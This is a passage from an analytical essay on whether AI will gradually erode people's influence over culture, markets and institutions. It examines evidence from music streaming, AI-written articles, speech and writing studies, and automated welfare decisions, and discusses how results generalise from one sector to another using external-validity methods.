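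Mistakenly deleting a track is worse than mislabelling it, because the musician can lose her income. Tidal has about 400 million tracks without an AI label. If its detector wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of them, which is the upper limit Deezer gives for its own detector, about 40,000 human-made tracks would be at risk of deletion. Tidal allows appeals, but many of those musicians might not notice that a song was gone.

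All three policies make upload counts a weaker measure of taste, because they also affect what people get to hear. Correction has been fairly quick, though. Tidal moved from labelling to a ban in five months, partly because a service can change its catalogue without waiting for a court or an election.

### AI-written articles

Online articles show a similar gap between what is published and what ranks in search results. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite studied 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used a detector to estimate which ones AI had written. By late 2024 AI was writing about half of new articles, and its share then stopped growing. But people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results, and AI had written 14%. If AI wrote half of all articles, a human-written article was about six times as likely to rank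 as an AI-written one.

The exact ratio isn't reliable. Many news sites block Common Crawl, so the archive probably contains too few human-written articles. The detector wrongly labeled about 4% of articles published before ChatGPT as AI-written, and it can't cleanly classify an article that AI drafted and an editor rewrote. Older pages may rank better simply because they have had more time to attract links.

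Google's software chose these results, and Graphite didn't measure how many people read them. The study is therefore weaker evidence about human taste than replays of a song would be. Its count also leaves out Google's AI summaries, which show machine-written text to far more people than most articles reach.

### What people say and write themselves

AI can also influence culture by changing the way people talk. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development identified words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and looked for them in recordings of academic talks. An early version of their study, covering about 280,000 YouTube videos, found that speakers used some of these words up to 51% more often in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release than before. A later version, covering 360,445 talks and 771,591 podcast episodes, also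 found an abrupt rise in their use.

A large percentage increase in the use of a rare word is hard to notice. If a word made up 10 of every million spoken words, a listener would hear it about once every 11 hours of speech. After a 51% increase, the listener would hear it about once every seven hours.

Some speakers may also have been reading aloud from text that ChatGPT had edited. Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek (2025) tried to avoid this by studying 22.1 million words of unscripted speech, mostly from podcasts about science and technology. Nearly three-quarters of the AI-associated words they tested became more common after 2022, while synonyms showed no consistent trend. Word use also changes without AI, and podcasters who discuss technology probably use chatbots more than most people. Together, the two studies make it likely that AI has had some influence on speech, but a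 preference for "delve" is harmless and is weak evidence about whether people's opinions or values have changed.

Research on writing measures the variety of ideas, which matters more. For a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write stories of about eight sentences. They randomly assigned each person to write alone, with one story idea from GPT-4, or with up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those by people who wrote alone, and weaker writers benefited most. But the stories written with one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than those written without AI.

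Each writer therefore had a reason to use AI, even though the collection as a whole became less varied. The experiment may exaggerate this effect, because everyone who wrote on the same topic got ideas from the same model and prompt, while people at home ask for different things. It could also understate the effect, because people at home return to the same few assistants for years, and the experiment covered only one very short story.

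The sameness can also favor one culture over another. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. This resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment in culture, where people may create more than ever but have less influence over how culture changes.

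### Whether taste will keep protecting people

Upload counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on culture. AI can produce half of all new music while people listen almost entirely to music made by people, and it can change how people write even if no AI-made music is uploaded. The protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on human selection, and streaming offers some evidence that this selection still works. It would protect people less if their taste followed whatever software showed them.

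Older research suggests that people's taste only partly follows apparent popularity. In a 2008 experiment, Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts let more than 12,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. For some participants, the researchers reversed the popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many of the songs falsely shown as popular then did become more popular, although the best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the ranking led them to music they didn't enjoy.

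Fake streams could mislead listeners in much the same way if they push a song up a chart. Finding out whether AI music changes listeners' taste would take a longer experiment. A streaming service could recommend AI songs to randomly chosen listeners for a year, then stop and see whether those listeners searched for more AI songs.

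## Comparing the cases: which results carry over

The table compares the settings described so far on the six features introduced at the start, the human role that software takes over, and how correction came about. "Cost of leaving" means what customers, workers, claimants or citizens lose by leaving.

| Setting | Role software takes over | Cost of leaving | Who pays | Cost of one automated act | Legal permission | Physical limits | Correction so far |
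|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and reference sites | Audience | Almost none | Mostly advertisers | About 0.1 cent | None needed | None | Two years; a regulator's order |
| Online shopping | Some choices and orders | Low | Shoppers | Very low | Stores' terms | Delivery | Days to weeks; returns, blocked agents |
| Stock trading | Traders' work and small decisions | Low | Investors | Very low | Broker and exchange rules | Few | Same day; exchanges cancelled trades |
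| Benefit decisions | Officials' work and decisions | Usually no alternative | Taxpayers | Very low | Benefits law, poorly enforced | None | Two to seven years; press, auditors, courts |
| Freelance work | Workers | Low | Clients | Cents | None needed | Few | Little |
| Ordinary employment | Some tasks, mainly beginners' | High | Employers | Varies | Licences in about a fifth of jobs | Varies | Little |
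| Prescription renewals | Part of doctors' work | Moderate | Patients | $4 fee | State waiver, medical review | Few | Months; a licensing board's protest |
| Driverless taxis | Drivers | Low | Riders | About 90 cents for the car alone | Permits | Cars, depots, travel time | Two weeks; a freeway ban |
| Public comments | Writers, sometimes senders | Very high | Campaign sponsors | Near zero | Weak identity checks | None | Eight months; a newspaper investigation |
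| Voting | None | Very high | Taxpayers | Not lawful | Eligible citizens only | Polling and counting | Two years or more; elections |
| Music streaming | Musicians, sometimes fake listeners | Low | Mostly subscribers | Cents per song | None needed | None | Months; services' own rules |

Conditions vary even on the web. People can easily leave both a news site and a shop, but only the news site loses income when software reads its pages for them. Advertising is the main source of income in just one of the eleven settings, so the loss of ad income is probably the web result least likely to recur elsewhere. Low-cost automation is much more common. For example, calculating another debt costs a welfare agency almost nothing, so low cost is a poor reason to treat the web as exceptional.

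How easily users can leave a system is a poor guide to how quickly its harms are corrected. Readers can leave Google in seconds, but publishers waited two years for a regulator to let them opt out of its summaries. Stock exchanges and California's motor vehicle department acted much faster, without anyone having to leave first. In both of those cases, the harm was easy to see and one body could stop the machines immediately. Neither condition is among the six features, but together they may matter more than ease of leaving.

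Looking for a typical case may be a mistake. Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, points out that finding one can be impossible when cases are few and different causes lead to the same outcome. Researchers who study individual cases therefore often limit their conclusions to settings that share certain features. For example, the finding that ad-funded publishers lose income when software reads their pages for people should apply to any ad-funded publisher, but not to a hospital.

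### Few cases and many features

Even narrow conclusions need enough cases to separate one feature's effect from another's. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) uses trials of microcredit, or small loans to poor households, in six countries to predict the effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. It describes each country's lending environment with nine terms, based on features such as interest rates and loan sizes. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, which is too few to separate the effects of all nine terms. Adding more borrowers within a country makes its result more precise but doesn't add a comparison.

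The table's eleven rows allow ten comparisons. These are too few to separate the effects of six features, because the effects depend on one another and the rows measure different outcomes. Easy exit, for example, probably matters more to a provider that depends on advertising revenue. The six features form 15 pairs, so allowing each pair to interact would mean estimating 21 effects.

Suppose a news site, which is easy to leave and ad-funded, loses 12 percentage points more of its income after automation than an organization with neither feature. This comparison alone can't show how much a subscription music service would lose, because the service is easy to leave but not ad-funded. Researchers can still narrow the range by adding assumptions. If the two effects simply add up and neither exceeds 10 points, easy exit must account for between 2 and 10 points. Assuming that neither exceeds 5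 would contradict the observed 12, because together they could account for at most 10. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range.

### Weighting results by type of situation

Another approach is to divide each setting into types of situation. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain it with an experiment in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles, weight it by that group's share of New York's population, and add everything up:

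P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and z is the type of person or situation. do(x) means that somebody brings x about, as in an experiment, rather than observing it. The asterisk marks the new setting, and Σ_z means adding over all the types. The probability of the outcome in the new setting is the average of its probabilities within each type, weighted by how common each type is in the new setting.

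In an invented example, once capable AI agents arrive, people delegate 30% of acts that are cheap, reversible and unlicensed, but only 1% of others. In a sector where 80% of acts are of the first kind, the delegation rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 1%, or 24.2%. In a sector where only 20% are, it is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1%, or 6.8%. On a part of the web where 90% are, it is 27.1%. Someone who applied that web rate to the sector with 20% would overestimate delegation there about fourfold.

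The type of act seems to matter in practice. In a survey cited by Digiday, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. In another survey, cited by iProUP, only 9% would let AI buy gifts unreviewed, though differences in wording may explain part of the gap. Coin-Turk reports that agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, totaling only $3.7 million, or about five cents each. Agents can therefore carry out many low-value acts and still handle a tiny share of the money.

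### When the weighting goes wrong

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers would rather list threats to a generalization than state the assumptions that would justify it, because stated assumptions attract criticism. Their formula rests on the explicit assumption that the effect within each type is the same in both settings.

The assumption can fail if researchers haven't measured the feature that matters. For example, they might have recorded language skill instead of age, where skill varies with age but doesn't itself affect the outcome. New Yorkers might have different skills because they are older, and the result would then need adjusting. But they might be the same age as people in Los Angeles and learn languages younger, in which case the original result would apply unchanged. Data on language skill alone can't show which explanation is right.

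The cost of an automated act is an equally unreliable guide to its importance. Most cheap acts online are trivial, such as opening a recipe. But a welfare agency can also process a claim cheaply, and its decision may determine whether someone can pay their rent.

The arrival of agents can also change the mix of situations, as when Utah relaxed its licensing rules for Doctronic's software. If it led a sector to make half its acts cheap, reversible and unlicensed, up from 20%, the delegation rate in the invented example would be 15.5% instead of 6.8%. The correct weights are then each situation's share after agents arrive, which is hard to know in advance.

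Weighting can't correct for a difference in how the outcome comes about. Shoppers delegate purchases to save themselves trouble, but benefits claimants don't choose whether their claims are automated. The agency decides, and it keeps the savings. The share of purchases that shoppers delegate therefore doesn't help predict the share of claims an agency will automate, however similar the acts look.

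Errors in predicting an effect in one setting from another can be large even when the mechanism is similar. *From Local to Global* (2019) studies a natural experiment found in many countries, where parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. When two settings differed by half a standard deviation in their measured characteristics, the prediction error was about as large as the effect itself, and a website and a welfare office surely differ by more than that.

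Researchers can check such predictions when many places run the same experiment. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) uses 680 studies from 65 sites to predict one site's result from another's and compare the prediction with the actual result. Nobody can yet do this across the eleven settings, because clicks, false debts and song plays have no common unit.

### The first ten energy trials and the next 101

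Early results can mislead even when they come from excellent experiments. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) found this in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million American households. In the trials, the company Opower worked with electric utilities to send people letters that compared their electricity use with that of 100 neighbors in similar-sized homes and gave tips for saving energy.

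In the first ten trials, which included about 508,000 households, the letters reduced electricity use by an average of 1.7%. In the next 101 trials, the average was 1.26%. To test whether the early results could have predicted the later ones, Allcott weighted the early households to match the later ones' characteristics. This predicted a reduction of about 1.67%, a third too high.

A second method, which assumed that each characteristic changed the savings by a fixed amount, gave about 1.92%, even further from the true figure. Later sites had more homes with electric heating (36% compared with 12%), and such homes saved more in the early trials, so it was reasonable to expect larger savings there, but other differences between the sites outweighed this one.

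The early utilities were unrepresentative. Utilities in wealthy, environmentalist areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities began with heavy users, who had more electricity to save, and added other customers later. For-profit utilities tended to join later and get weaker results. An earlier study, in which researchers hand-delivered neighbor comparisons to about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, found effects three to six times as large as those in the first ten trials.

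Allcott doesn't conclude that experiments are useless. Randomized trials elsewhere predicted a utility's savings better than non-experimental estimates from the utility itself.

AI doesn't reach people or sectors in random order either. When people can choose whether to use it, the first users tend to be the most willing. In the survey cited by Digiday, 62% of early adopters said they would let an agent complete a purchase without checking it, twice the share among all consumers. A study of today's users would therefore probably overestimate how much other people will delegate, unless those people become more willing as agents improve.

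The bias could also go the other way. Allcott notes that organizations willing to test a new program may already have many effective ones, so the new program adds less for them than it would elsewhere. With AI, the bias depends largely on who decides to automate. An institution deciding for other people may start where it expects the largest savings and the weakest objections, so early cases could overstate both the savings and the harm.

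Levy warns in *Case Studies* that choosing only cases with the same outcome can distort estimates of what caused it. The Australian, Michigan and Dutch benefit systems all became scandals, and systems that work well seldom lead to a public inquiry. These three cases are therefore good evidence of how automated decisions can fail, but not of how often they do.

AI systems change quickly, whereas Opower's letters at least stayed much the same from one utility to the next. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from one model version, or from experienced users, may not hold for other versions or users. The same caution applies to Goldstein's confidence in experiments on AI agents.

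### Easy cases and hard cases

A case can be useful because it is unusual. If a theory succeeds where conditions are against it, it will probably succeed elsewhere. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the singer's line about New York, "if I can make it there I can make it anywhere". Similarly, a theory that fails where everything favors it is unlikely to do better elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor use this second kind of argument when they reason from software engineering.

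Software can easily replace people on the web, which makes the gradual disempowerment hypothesis more likely to hold there. If people keep their influence even after software takes over most of their activity, the hypothesis has failed an easy test. If they lose it, the result is less informative, because the web's advertising or lack of licensing might explain the loss. Bennett describes such reasoning as updating a degree of belief, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how much each result should change confidence in the hypothesis.

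Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 50% chance of being right. She thinks people have a 90% chance of losing influence on the web if it is right and, because of advertising, a 60% chance even if it is wrong. Her belief in the hypothesis then rises only to 60% if people lose influence, but falls to 20% if they keep it.

Good news from the web is this reassuring only if correction elsewhere is at least as strong. Even if the hypothesis is right, people online might keep their influence because they can leave easily. If easy exit lowers their chance of losing influence under the hypothesis from 90% to 65%, seeing them keep it would reduce her belief in the hypothesis only from 50% to about 47%. She would then have little reason to be less worried about a welfare office that claimants can't leave.

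Bad results from the web would be weak evidence about medicine or voting, because legal barriers may keep software from taking over in those areas. But the barriers don't guarantee that people will be treated well if software does take over. A patient who relies on one insurer could be worse off than a reader who relies on one search engine, because she can't switch as easily and a mistake can do her more harm.

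### Trading and welfare offices as alternatives to the web

Stock trading is a better test of what happens when programs compete and deal mostly with one another. It has a much longer record than shopping agents, and exchanges keep detailed data on orders and prices. Slower traders have probably lost money to faster ones, which is the kind of competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to push people out.

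The trading case is a poor test of what happens to people with nothing left to offer, because investors kept their shares. Cancelling a trade is also much easier than making up for the years someone spent worrying about a false debt.

Automated welfare decisions test the central claim more directly, because software removed many of the points at which an official could refuse to do harm, and claimants had nowhere else to go. Michigan also allows a rough comparison of decisions made with and without staff. But competition played little part, because no rival agency was forcing Australia to automate. The Australian government also wanted to recover more money from claimants, so it is hard to separate the harm caused by automation from the harm caused by the policy.

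The welfare cases deserve more weight than the web on questions about people who can't leave, while trading is more relevant to competitive markets. Neither shows what happens when software replaces an audience. News and music are better evidence for that.

Medicare's trial of AI review in six states could eventually provide a better comparison. Patients in those states have the same public insurance as patients elsewhere, so researchers could compare wrongful refusals and the time taken to correct them. They would first need to check that the six states had similar records to the other states before the trial and didn't differ from them in other important ways.

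### When sectors affect one another

Even a perfect comparison of sectors could miss some of AI's effects. As Bennett explains, statistical generalizations usually assume that treating one unit doesn't affect another's outcome. Sectors of the same society don't meet that assumption. Journalists helped expose Robodebt, Michigan's false fraud findings and the emails to California's air board. If AI summaries leave newspapers with fewer reporters, officials' mistakes may last longer, even at agencies that use no AI.

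Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found in 2020 that American local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closed. On a $10 million loan, that is $5,000 to $11,000 a year. They attribute the increase to weaker monitoring of officials. The same could happen wherever AI causes a newspaper to close, though the study isn't about AI.

A comparison between offices would understate this kind of harm. Imagine two welfare offices that each take 12 months to correct a mistake. Automation adds three months at one office, and the loss of reporters to AI adds three months at both. The automated office now takes 18 months and the other takes 15. The three-month difference between them is only half of the delay AI caused at the automated office, and it leaves out the three months AI added at the other.

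Lost wages could also weaken people's influence on politics. They would have less to give to campaigns, unions and newspapers, while companies would have more to spend on lobbying. A sector with strong legal protections could therefore lose them because of what happened in a less protected sector, even if its own record looked reassuring until the law changed.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to limit the damage in one area can shift it to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays people who have lost their wages, those people become more dependent on the state just as it becomes less dependent on them. If the state tries to protect culture from AI, officials gain more control over what people read and say. Giving individuals more power over the state avoids that problem but makes the state more vulnerable to harmful changes in public opinion.

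They also point out that the links between sectors are neutral toward human interests. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence laws and public attitudes. But public opinion and the law turned against smoking, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022. Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of opposition. The tobacco case supports his point, although the change took more than half a century.

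Whether losses spread without limit depends on how much further loss each one causes. Say people lose one unit of economic influence. This weakens them politically, which makes them lose another half unit of economic influence. If each loss is half as large as the one before, the total approaches two units. If each is 90% as large, it approaches ten. If the losses don't shrink at all, the total keeps growing until people have no influence left.

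The catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues fear seems to require rounds of effects that shrink very slowly or not at all. Effects that fade quickly could still do serious harm, but would leave people with more power to respond. There is little evidence about which is more likely. Researchers could start by finding the towns where newspapers lost the most readers to AI summaries, then checking whether officials' mistakes lasted longer there than in similar towns.
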